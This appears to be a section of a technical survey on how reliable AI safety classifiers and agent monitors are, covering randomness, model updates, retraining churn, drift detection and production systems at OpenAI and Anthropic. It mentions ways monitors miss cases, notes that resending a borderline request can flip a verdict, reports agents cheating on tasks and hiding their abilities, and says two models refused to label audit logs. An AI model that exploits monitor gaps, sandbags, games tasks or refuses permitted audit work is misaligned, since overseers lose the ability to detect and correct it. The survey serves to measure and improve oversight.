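Policy-following guards have more trouble with long policies whose rules depend on each other. Zhang and colleagues gave models 1,000 conversations and asked which rules each one violated, at three levels of difficulty. The table shows how often a model identified exactly the right set of rules.

| Model and method | Independent rules | Rules with exceptions and conditions | Invented concepts |
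|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, whole policy | 54.0% | 35.3% | 12.9% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, whole policy | 38.6% | 2.0% | 0.2% |
| GPT-5.5, one rule at a time | 47.8% | 51.5% | 12.1% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, one rule at a time | 46.5% | 42.3% | 8.0% |
| DynaGuard-8B, one rule at a time | 6.5% | 0.0% | 0.1% |

Splitting the policy nearly closed the gap between gpt-oss-safeguard and GPT-5.5 on independent rules, but gpt-oss-safeguard remained nine points behind on rules with exceptions. Splitting also requires a separate call for each rule, an average of 16 to 33 per conversation, and someone has to work out which exceptions belong with which rule.

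The scores exaggerate how badly these models would do as safety classifiers. A typical conversation violates about six rules, and missing even one counts as complete failure, whereas a filter that only blocks or passes conversations needs to find just one violation. The scores may also favour general-purpose models from the same families as the frontier models that wrote the policies and voted on the labels.

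## Repeated runs, model updates and retraining

A classifier's verdicts can change even when its policy and prompt stay the same. The model's answers may be partly random, the vendor may replace the model, the developer may retrain it, or users may start writing in new ways. Examination boards face similar changes in human raters, and many of their methods also work on models.

### Randomness in a fixed model

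When a model writes its verdict, the sampling temperature T divides the logits, as in temperature scaling. The model writes "unsafe" with probability σ(d/T), where d is the "unsafe" logit minus the "safe" logit. If d is 3.5, the model writes "safe" in 3% of runs at T = 1, so two runs disagree about 6% of the time. At T = 0.5 it writes "safe" about once in a thousand runs, and at T = 0 it always picks the likelier word. A guard model that compares p(unsafe) with a threshold doesn't sample, and neither does a prompted generalist if its developer reads the token probabilities.

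Some randomness remains at temperature 0. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, attribute it to the server, where the exact logits depend on the hardware and on which other requests are in the same batch. They sent GPT-4.1 the single letter "x" repeatedly for two weeks, and the probabilities it returned fluctuated around their averages. Noise this small should flip only verdicts with a logit gap near zero. Written reasoning can amplify it, because one changed word early on can lead to a different argument. As Yaldiz and colleagues found, the model then gives the verdict its argument supports with near-total confidence.

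Several researchers have had models repeat the same judgement to see how often the verdict changes. Weng and colleagues collected three safety verdicts on each record of an agent's actions. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant had their 11 models repeatedly choose the safer of two responses. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (Ayyagari, 2026) and *The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) tested judgements of general quality, with models picking the better of two answers.

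| Study | Temperature | Runs per item | Verdicts that changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weng and colleagues | 0 | 3 | 0.7% (Claude Haiku 4.5) to 6.8% (GPT-5.4-mini) |
| Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant | 0 | At least 2 | 0% (Mistral 8x7b) to 5.7% (GPT-4 Turbo) |
| Ayyagari | 0 | 10 | 0.13% (Claude Haiku 4.5) to 9.7% (Claude Sonnet 4.5) |
| Yagubyan | 1 | 50 | 13.6% on average, for two small GPT models |

How often a model disagrees with itself depends partly on the test. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave inconsistent answers on 0.7% of items under Weng and colleagues' main policy and on 7.6% under a second, perhaps because the second made more items borderline. Yagubyan's 13.6% is high partly because the two answers in each pair were about equally good. Their order also varied from run to run, so the figure may include a preference for whichever answer comes first.

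These changes mostly cancel out in totals. Ayyagari's main judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, changed about 5% of its verdicts on two benchmarks, yet all ten runs put the same models at the top. In Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant's tests, no win rate moved by more than a percentage point. That is stable enough for a researcher comparing chatbots. But averaging doesn't help a user whose message the classifier blocks, and an attacker with a borderline request may get a different verdict by sending it again.

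Agreement can be much worse when models sample freely. Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Rating Roulette*, asked three open models, three times each, whether a summary was consistent with its source article. Krippendorff's alpha between runs was 0.33 for Llama 3.1, 0.63 for a version of DeepSeek-R1 and 0.79 for Qwen3-32B. If each model used both labels equally often, these values mean that two runs disagreed on about 34%, 19% and 11% of the summaries, respectively. Subasic and colleagues found a similarly sharp drop in agreement at a temperature of 0.7. Models' own refusals of harmful requests vary less. In *The Instability of Safety* (2025), a single run matched the verdict from repeated samples 98.7% of the time at temperature 0 and 90.3% at temperature 1.

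A developer can turn sampling off or take a vote. Haldar and Hockenmaier compared the two by balanced accuracy:

| Model | Average single run | Majority of three | Sampling off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 59.1% | 61.4% | 58.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 69.8% | 72.3% | 69.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 79.4% | 80.6% | 79.2% |

They conclude that turning sampling off hurts performance, but that is true only in comparison with the vote. Compared with an average single run, the loss is no bigger than the ordinary spread between runs. Turning sampling off therefore makes results repeatable with little change in accuracy, while voting adds one to two and a half points at three times the cost.

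Three runs aren't enough to settle the hardest cases. Yagubyan needed 11 runs for the majority verdict to match the 50-run verdict 95% of the time. That figure is an average across questions that varied widely, with flip rates of about 5% or less for half of them and above 20% for more than a quarter. It therefore makes sense to run each message two or three times and add more runs only if the verdicts differ.

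Repeatability is also a poor guide to quality. Among the 14 judges in *Reliability without Validity* (2026), Qwen 3 8B had the highest agreement between runs on one benchmark, with an alpha of 0.992. But swapping the order of the two answers it was comparing changed 19% of its verdicts on that benchmark and 37% on a second.

### Updates to hosted models

A vendor can change a model between one request and the next. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) found that GPT-4's accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84% with the March 2023 version to 51% with the June version, partly because the June version was less likely to reason step by step when asked. GPT-3.5 improved on the same task.

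Performance on other tasks changed little. In *Knowledge Distillation in Automated Annotation* (2024), GPT-4 repeated 14 text classification tasks in November 2023, six months after the first run. Accuracy rose by 0.007 and F1 by 0.022, though individual verdicts may have changed in both directions.

In newer work on safety verdicts, Weng and colleagues reran their judges some time after the main experiment, and they warn that the models may have changed in between. The table gives the share of verdicts that changed when they swapped the strict policy for the lenient one, and the share that changed between identical runs.

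| Judge | Policy swap, first round | Policy swap, later round | Identical runs, first round | Identical runs, later round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 70.5% | 62.0% | 5.0% | 3.7% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 61.5% | 64.0% | 6.8% | 6.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 35.0% | 38.5% | 1.1% | 4.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 32.0% | 24.0% | 0.7% | 2.3% |

For Claude Haiku 4.5, the policy swap changed 64 of 200 verdicts in the first round and 48 in the later one. If both rounds used the same items, noise between runs would alter only about nine of those comparisons, and these changes would partly cancel out, so noise can hardly explain a net fall of 16. Either the model or the way the vendor runs it probably changed between rounds.

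Asking for a dated version should prevent this, but *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) describes a case in which it may not have. The researchers measured how strongly a GPT-4o evaluator's preferences carried over to an agent that adapts to them. This measure averaged 1.18 over eight runs in May 2026 and was exactly zero in all eight runs in June, with the same dated version of GPT-4o. The researchers considered an unannounced update the only plausible explanation. But a fault in the program that reads the evaluator's answers could also produce eight exact zeros, so this is weak evidence that dated versions change.

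In a much broader study, Chauvin and colleagues sent hourly requests to 189 hosted models at ten providers for more than four months and tested whether the returned probabilities had shifted. At six of the providers, they detected between 0.8 and 2.2 changes per model per year. Their test also detects new hardware or software, so some of these changes may never have affected a verdict. Providers can also withdraw dated versions. Ayyagari planned to compare two versions of Gemini Pro, but the platform withdrew the older one during the study.

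Trained classifiers have the same problem when a vendor hosts them. Perspective API, a toxicity classifier from Google's Jigsaw unit, scored about 100,000 texts for a public dataset in 2020. *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues, 2023) rescored the same texts with the version live in February 2023. The number of prompts scored as toxic fell from 21,744 to 11,676. About 10,000 changed from toxic to non-toxic, and 232 changed the other way.

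A platform that removed everything scoring above 0.5 would have stopped removing nearly half of those prompts, even if its own code hadn't changed. Lowering the threshold could have caught some of them again, but it wouldn't have restored the old classifier, because the scores didn't all change in the same way. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the output of six methods for making models less toxic, one method looked worse relative to the others than before, and another looked better.

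### Retraining with a different seed

A developer who holds a guard model's weights avoids silent updates, but retraining can still change the model's behavior. Gomez, Machado and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Arbitrariness in Content Moderation*, tested how much. They fine-tuned a small language model 40 times on the same examples to detect toxic text, changing only the random seed, which sets the final layer's starting weights and the order of the examples. They kept the 35 versions that were about as accurate as a public version of the classifier, then repeated the experiment with a second model and kept 16 of 20 versions.

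| Classifier | Versions compared | Texts on which any two versions disagree | Average disagreement between two versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToxiGen classifier | 35 | 34.2% | 8.3% |
| Jigsaw classifier | 16 | 23.9% | 6.9% |

For a developer who retrains once, the 8.3% figure is more relevant than the 34.2% that has attracted the attention. The 34.2% grows with the number of versions compared, just as flip rates grow with the number of paraphrases. The 8.3% is close to the effect of wording in Zhang's experiment, so a study that tests only one copy of a guard model may miss as much variation as wording causes. The texts differ, though, and the match may be a coincidence.

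Equally accurate versions can share most of their errors. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025) cites a rule that independently trained models disagree about as often as each one is wrong. Gomez and colleagues' versions disagreed far less. On ToxiGen, the public version is wrong on about 17% of texts, while two retrained versions disagreed on 6.8%. If the retrained versions were as accurate as the public one, about four fifths of each one's errors were on texts the other also got wrong.

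With the Jigsaw classifier, conflicting verdicts were more than twice as common for racist speech as for speech attacking women or men. The versions also disagreed about some sentences on which every human annotator had agreed. The classifiers were small and the texts were deliberately difficult, so a current guard model would probably change fewer verdicts on ordinary traffic.

Engineers call this predictive churn. *Model Agreement via Anchoring* (2026) notes that churn without a gain in accuracy can needlessly disrupt systems built around the earlier model, such as a review team that has learned which flags to expect. The developer can at least check for churn before switching by running both versions on the same messages, and can keep the old weights in case the new ones are worse.

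### Changes in what people write

Freezing a model's weights does not protect it from changes in language. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) distinguishes data drift, in which the inputs change, from concept drift, in which the right answer to the same input changes. A new nickname for a drug is data drift, while a harmless word becoming a slur is concept drift, because a label that used to be correct is now wrong.

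Explaining recent slang improved the judges' scores in Alloula and colleagues' experiment. A developer can define a new term immediately in the prompt of a generalist or policy-following classifier, but has to retrain a conventional guard model, which causes churn. A change of form can reduce performance more than new words do, as it did for Kramár and colleagues' short-prompt probe.

### Comparison with human drift

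| Source of change | Closest human case | Pace | How a developer can find it | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Randomness | A rater who gives a different mark on a second reading | Constant | Rerun the same messages | Threshold the score, or vote |
| Vendor's update | A new rater working under the old one's name | Sudden | Rerun old messages regularly | New threshold or another model |
| Retraining | An equally good replacement | Sudden, on a known date | Run both versions side by side | Keep the old weights |
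| New content | A rater who doesn't know the slang | Usually gradual | Label fresh messages | Define the term, or retrain |

When examiners' marking standards drift, the effects partly cancel out in a pupil's total, but an update to a hosted model applies to every message at once, so nothing offsets its effect. A change in a model is easier to reverse, however, because a developer who has saved the weights can restore the earlier standard exactly. An examination board can't do this with an examiner whose marking has drifted.

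### Detecting a change with anchors

Pozzobon and colleagues recommend keeping a control set of texts and rescoring it every time, which is the same as the examiners' anchor method. The method works well for models because a fixed model, unlike a human moderator, won't come to recognise repeated anchors, and a developer can rescore the whole set in minutes.

*RADE* (2026) proposes a simple statistic, the share of anchors on which the old and new versions give different outcomes:

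D = P(f_old(x) ≠ f_new(x))

D doesn't show whether the new verdicts are better, and it is never zero for a noisy model. For GPT-5.4-mini, it would be about 7% even without an update. The developer therefore needs to run the old version twice for comparison, and needs correct labels to tell whether the miss rate has changed.

Suppose the miss rate rises by five points. Let a be the share of harmful anchors that the old version caught and the new one misses, and b the share that goes the other way, so that a − b is 0.05. For an 80% chance of detecting the rise at the usual 5% significance level, the number of harmful anchors needed is about

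n = (1.96√(a + b) + 0.84√(a + b − (a − b)²))² / (a − b)²

| Newly missed | Newly caught | Harmful anchors needed |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0% | 155 |
| 7.5% | 2.5% | 310 |
| 12.5% | 7.5% | 625 |
| Different messages each time, misses rise from 20% to 25% | – | 1,090 before and 1,090 after |

Reusing the same anchors greatly reduces the number needed because easy messages, which both versions get right, no longer add noise. The second row is a reasonable planning figure, given that noise alone changes up to 7% of verdicts and retraining about 8%. With 320 harmful anchors, a developer might find 24 new misses and 8 new catches. A split that uneven would occur by chance less than 1% of the time. Weng and colleagues similarly calculated that 300 items gave them a better than 85% chance of detecting a five-point effect.

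Detecting a change in the false alarm rate requires a separate, larger set of harmless anchors. If a monitor flags 1% of harmless messages, a rise to 1.5% means 50% more false alarms. Detecting that rise takes about 3,100 anchors if 1% of the verdicts change. Collecting this many harmless messages is easy.

Nightly tests at the 5% level would raise about 18 false alarms a year. A 0.1% level cuts that to roughly one every three years, but the planned number of harmful anchors rises from 310 to about 680.

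A cheaper test can indicate when to run the anchors. Chauvin and colleagues request a single token many times, average the log probability of each possible token, and compare the averages from two dates. They randomly reshuffle the responses between the dates to estimate how large a difference chance would produce. In their experiments, the test could detect a single step of fine-tuning, and hourly checks at GPT-4.1's prices would cost $0.14 a year. The method needs token probabilities, but only 23% of the models they could reach through one large gateway returned them.

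*Test Before You Deploy* (2026) proposes automatic gates that block an update until it meets set standards. A gate works for a retrained guard model, or for a hosted one if the vendor keeps the old version running. If the vendor has already replaced the model, the developer can only use the anchors to see what changed, and then has to refit the threshold and the temperature or move to another model.

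Fixed anchors contain only old messages, so they can't reveal new slang. *RADE* therefore recommends also testing each update on a fresh set. Without reuse, detecting a five-point rise in misses takes more messages, about 1,090 harmful ones from each period. If 1% of traffic is harmful, finding that many at random means labelling about 109,000 messages each time. Labelling only the messages that the classifier scores as suspicious would take far fewer labels, but it could leave out harmful messages in slang the classifier doesn't know.

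## Evidence from systems in use

Live traffic has the real mix of harmless and harmful messages, which benchmarks lack, but it is unlabeled. Operators usually have people review only the messages a classifier flags, so they learn how many flags were right but little about the messages it passed. In the first section's example, the classifier flagged 149 of 1,000 messages, and reviewers would find that 56 were harmful and 93 were false alarms. They wouldn't see the 14 harmful messages it passed, and their records would be the same if it had passed 140.

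The easiest figure to publish is the flag rate F, the share of all traffic that a classifier flags. False alarms can't outnumber flags, so with prevalence π,

false-alarm rate ≤ F / (1 − π)

When harmful messages are rare, the false positive rate can be at most about F, the flag rate. The flag rate doesn't limit misses in the same way, since a classifier that never flags anything has a flag rate of zero and misses every harmful message.

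### OpenAI's filter and policy reader

Safety Reasoner, OpenAI's internal policy-following classifier, is too slow to check all of a platform's content. In domains such as biology and self-harm, OpenAI therefore first runs small, fast classifiers, tuned for high recall, to find relevant content for Safety Reasoner to review. Safety Reasoner can clear their false alarms, but it never receives the harmful messages they miss.

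In some launches, safety reasoning has used as much as 16% of total compute. OpenAI often launches a model with strict policies and a lot of compute for applying them, then adjusts the policies as it learns about the risks in production, so an error rate from the first week might not describe the system a few months later. To limit delays, OpenAI sometimes lets the user's conversation continue while Safety Reasoner runs, and intervenes if the check finds something unsafe.

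OpenAI's announcement gives the compute share but no miss rate or false-alarm rate for either stage in production. The published benchmark scores for Safety Reasoner can't substitute for these rates because they exclude the filter that runs before it.

### Anthropic's constitutional classifiers

Anthropic's constitutional classifiers are guard models trained on examples that language models generate from a "constitution", a set of rules the company writes about what is allowed. The first generation, from 2025, had one classifier for requests and another for answers. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that this generation increased compute by 23.7% and the refusal rate on harmless queries by 0.38 percentage points. The news site Neuronfeed reports that the refusal figure came from 5,000 conversations, which makes it 19 extra refusals, and that the increase was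 not statistically significant.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes three steps Anthropic took to reduce the computation its classifiers need. All four systems in the table screen only for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

| System | Compute relative to the first row | Production queries flagged | Serious failures found by paid testers |
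|---|---|---|---|
| Separate request and answer classifiers | 100% | 0.073% | 13 in 695,000 attempts |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150% | 0.038% | 2 in 226,000 |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8% | 0.036% | 5 in 569,000 |
| Probe, then a larger classifier | 3.5% | 0.050% | 1 in 198,000 |

The exchange classifier reads each answer together with the request, which takes more compute because a larger model has to follow the answer as it is written. In the next system, a model about a third of the size screens all traffic and passes about 10% of it to the larger classifier. If the larger classifier uses 1 unit of compute per query, this arrangement uses an average of 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 units, with 77% of that in the first stage. Further reductions therefore had to come from the first stage. The final system uses a probe there, which Cunningham and colleagues had tested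 in the earlier study of reused representations.

The probe reads the activations of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and escalates about 5.5% of traffic to a classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5. The second stage doesn't simply overrule the first. The system averages their logits:

z = 0.55 × z(probe) + 0.45 × z(classifier)

Averaging the probe's and the classifier's scores helps because the two make partly different mistakes. On recorded attacks, the probe's scores correlated less with the classifier's than two separate classifiers' scores did with each other. Anthropic puts the extra compute at about 1% on Claude Opus 4 traffic. This is far below OpenAI's 16%, but Anthropic's system covers one family of harms and doesn't reason in writing.

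The team measured the final system's flag rate in a shadow deployment, which runs a classifier on real traffic without acting on its verdicts. From 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026, the system would have refused 0.05% of queries to Claude Sonnet 4.5. The probe escalated about 5.5% of queries, and the system flagged fewer than 1% of those.

In its announcement, Anthropic calls the 0.05% a refusal rate "on harmless queries", but the paper defines it as the share of all queries refused and does not report any check of how many were harmless. If one query in 10,000 was a real attempt to get help with a weapon and the system caught them all, a fifth of its flags were right. Even if every refused query was harmless, the false-alarm rate can't be much above 0.05%. That is one twentieth of the 1% allowed for some of the monitors in earlier sections, though a low rate is easier to reach on a subject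 that few people ask about.

The announcement also reports an 87% drop in refusals, but that figure compares the 0.05% with the 0.38 points from the small 2025 sample. The drop is about a third when measured against the 0.073% in the table's first row, and the final system flags slightly more queries than the two before it. The system improved much more on cost than on refusals.

A threshold chosen on a test set can transfer poorly to live traffic. The team set the first two systems to each flag 0.1% of conversations in WildChat, a public collection, but in production one flagged nearly twice as many queries as the other.

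A low average refusal rate can also hide frequent refusals for a few users. In offline tests, the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did. If 1% of queries concerned biology or chemistry and all the flags were on those queries, an overall refusal rate of 0.05% would mean refusing one in twenty of them.

Anthropic couldn't identify misses from production traffic, so it paid people to look for them. It counted a method as a serious failure if it got answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, each at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's. The final system had the lowest failure rate, but that rate is based on one failure in 198,000 attempts. At the first system's rate, testers would expect 3.7 failures in that many attempts, and would find one or none about 12% of the time by chance. The count also depends on who does the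 testing. No paid tester found a method that worked on all eight questions for the third system, but experts outside the programme did.

### Learning when to ask a person

Anthropic's second stage is another classifier. Escalating to a person costs much more, so it matters how well the confidence score ranks wrong verdicts below right ones. Bachar and colleagues, most of whom work at the company Zefr, built their error-predicting model to improve that ranking for moderation teams, but tested it on labelled datasets, not live traffic.

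The prompted model's two extra answers also help to direct the work. An item with inconclusive evidence might go to a senior reviewer, while a series of items on which the policy is inconclusive suggests that somebody should rewrite it. The model states its confidence both as a number and as one of five bands. From the token probabilities p, the team calculates the highest probability, the margin between the top two, and the entropy,

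H = −Σᵢ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

which is highest when the model spreads its probability evenly. A ridge regression, a linear model with a penalty on large weights, combines these signals into one estimate of the chance that the verdict is right. Verdicts below a threshold go to a person.

The largest gain was for GPT-4o-mini on OpenAI's moderation dataset. Its published scores imply the counts below for 900 verdicts, 150 of them wrong. The last three columns give the total cost as a multiple of the cost of one human review, counting each error once. The first of these columns uses the team's own price ratio.

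| Rule | Sent to a person | Errors caught | Errors left | Cost if an error costs 1.6 reviews | 10 reviews | 20 reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept every verdict | 0 | 0 | 150 | 234 | 1,500 | 3,000 |
| Escalate small margins | 331 | 117 | 33 | 383 | 661 | 991 |
| Learned model | 148 | 105 | 45 | 218 | 598 | 1,048 |

Selective risk falls from 17% with no escalation to about 6% under both escalation rules, but the learned model requires less than half as many reviews as the margin rule. Of the items the learned model escalates, 71% are errors, compared with 35% for the margin rule.

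The learned model's higher AUROC, 0.93 against 0.84 for the margin, explains most of this difference. A developer who raises the confidence threshold enough to catch a particular error must also send reviewers every correct verdict with lower confidence than that error. With 750 correct verdicts, the average number sent to reviewers this way is (1 − AUROC) × 750, or about 123 for the margin and 49 for the learned model.

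The best rule still depends on the cost of an error. The team based that cost on customers lost through moderation mistakes, which may be far less than the cost of the harm itself. At these settings, the margin rule catches 12 more errors, so it is cheaper once an undetected error costs more than about 15 times as much as a review. A developer could then also set the learned model to escalate more items.

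Besides the double counting, the team's published dollar savings are unreliable because the reported costs are inconsistent. With escalation decisions fixed, the total cost can only rise as reviews become more expensive. Yet the paper's cost for GPT-4o-mini falls from 78 to 38 as the cost of a review rises from 0.4 to 0.64 of the cost of an error, then rises to 178 at 0.9.

The ranking itself may look better in this test than it would in use. The team removed correct verdicts that closely resembled wrong ones, apparently before splitting the data into training and test sets, which would leave fewer hard cases in the test. The learned model also had about 3,500 labelled examples to train on. On the videos, where it had about 800, it ranked errors slightly worse than entropy alone for GPT-4o (AUROC 0.84 against 0.85) and much worse for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite (0.68 against 0.75).

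### Monitors of AI agents

AI companies also use classifiers to monitor the agents their own staff use. LLMBase's *OpenAI Coding Agents Monitoring System Tracks Chain-of-Thought for Misalignment* (2026) describes a system in which GPT-5.4 Thinking, a general-purpose model, reviews the actions and written reasoning of OpenAI's coding agents. The system sent about 1,000 moderate-severity alerts for human review and flagged everything that employees had reported independently.

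The employees' reports provide some evidence about how often the monitor misses incidents, because they came from outside the monitor. The strength of that evidence depends on the number of reports. If there were ten, a monitor that misses 26% of such incidents would have about a 5% chance of catching them all. With thirty, a monitor that misses 10% would have about the same chance. Employees also tend to report what is easy to notice, so even a large number of reports is weak evidence about subtle misbehaviour.

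By October the system had several stages, which OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists as activation probes, a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent and a further automated investigation, followed by a human response. The company validates the system on recorded incidents and audits current internal traffic. Recorded incidents allow an exact count of misses, but only for failures that somebody has already found.

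OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that limited internal use of a model built for long tasks revealed failures that the company's existing tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from those failures and added monitoring of the agent's whole course of action before restoring limited access. A miss rate measured on the old tests would not have included these failures. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) accordingly treats monitoring in deployment as one source of evidence alongside fixed tests and adversarial audits.

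*How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) reports an outside test of prompted models' error rates on agents' logs. Human reviewers had labelled the logs for METR, a group that evaluates AI systems. At a 5% false-alarm rate, the strongest models caught nearly all cases of cheating on a task and about 80% of cases in which an agent hid its abilities. The logs come from benchmark tasks, and the agents that hid their abilities had typically been told to, so spontaneous cases may be harder to spot.

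Two newer models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5, refused to label the logs. Hall and Thompson suspect that a different prompt would have solved this, but they kept METR's wording so that the results would be comparable. Accuracy scores can leave out such failures. A guard model fine-tuned to output only "safe" or "unsafe" should rarely refuse.

When METR investigated a hack by a swarm of AI agents, it spent roughly $400,000 on having models analyse about 1,300 transcripts, some of them millions of tokens long. Its investigators found that one of these models, GPT-5.6 Sol, often uncritically adopted the perspective of the agent whose transcript it was reading. Rerunning the model wouldn't expose this error if the transcript swayed it the same way each time.

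Hall and Thompson conclude that prompted auditors are not good enough where nearly every case must be caught, but are extremely useful for estimating how common misbehaviour is. The second claim needs a condition. If an auditor has recall r and false-alarm rate f, the estimate of prevalence is

π = (F − f) / (r − f)

If a classifier catches 80% of misbehaviour, has a false-alarm rate of 5% and flags 6% of cases, the estimated rate of misbehaviour is 1.3%. If the false-alarm rate is really 5.5%, the estimate falls to 0.7%. When misbehaviour is rare, a small error in the false-alarm rate can therefore halve or double the estimate.

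### Estimating the misses

An operator can measure misses directly by having people label a random sample of what the classifier passed, but the sample must be large when misses are rare. The earlier system screened a million messages and passed 949,150, of which 100 were harmful. That is about one in 9,500, so labelling 10,000 passed messages would turn up about one miss. Estimating the proportion of passed messages that are harmful to within half its value in either direction would take nearly 150,000 labels.

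Sampling by score requires fewer labels. In a staged system like Anthropic's, about 54,500 queries per million reach the second stage and are allowed through, while the probe allows 945,000 through without sending them to the second stage. If 60 misses are in the first group and 40 in the second, labelling 5,000 queries from each would find five or six misses in the first and probably none in the second. The operator can estimate the total in each group by dividing each count by the share sampled, but the misses that the probe most confidently scored as harmless are the hardest to count, because finding none in 5,000 queries is compatible with more than 500 among the 945,000.

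A second source of reports can help, as the employees' reports did at OpenAI. Suppose a monitor catches 90 real incidents, employees report 20, and 15 are on both lists. The monitor caught 15 of the employees' 20, which suggests a recall of 75% and a total of 120 incidents. This estimate works only if the monitor and the employees detect incidents independently. If both catch the obvious ones, the recall estimate is too high.

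Users' reactions provide another signal. OpenAI has had reasoning models read real conversations for signs that the assistant failed the user, including signs the user gave unknowingly. For a safety classifier, this should reveal false alarms better than misses, because people will often object or rephrase when a harmless question is refused but have no reason to complain when they get the harmful help they wanted.

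All these methods require access to the traffic, so outsiders depend on what operators choose to publish. Companies have much more commercial reason to publish a low flag rate than an audit that found many misses. A flag rate would be much more informative if the operator also published how many messages human reviewers had checked among those the classifier passed, how it chose them and how many were harmful.
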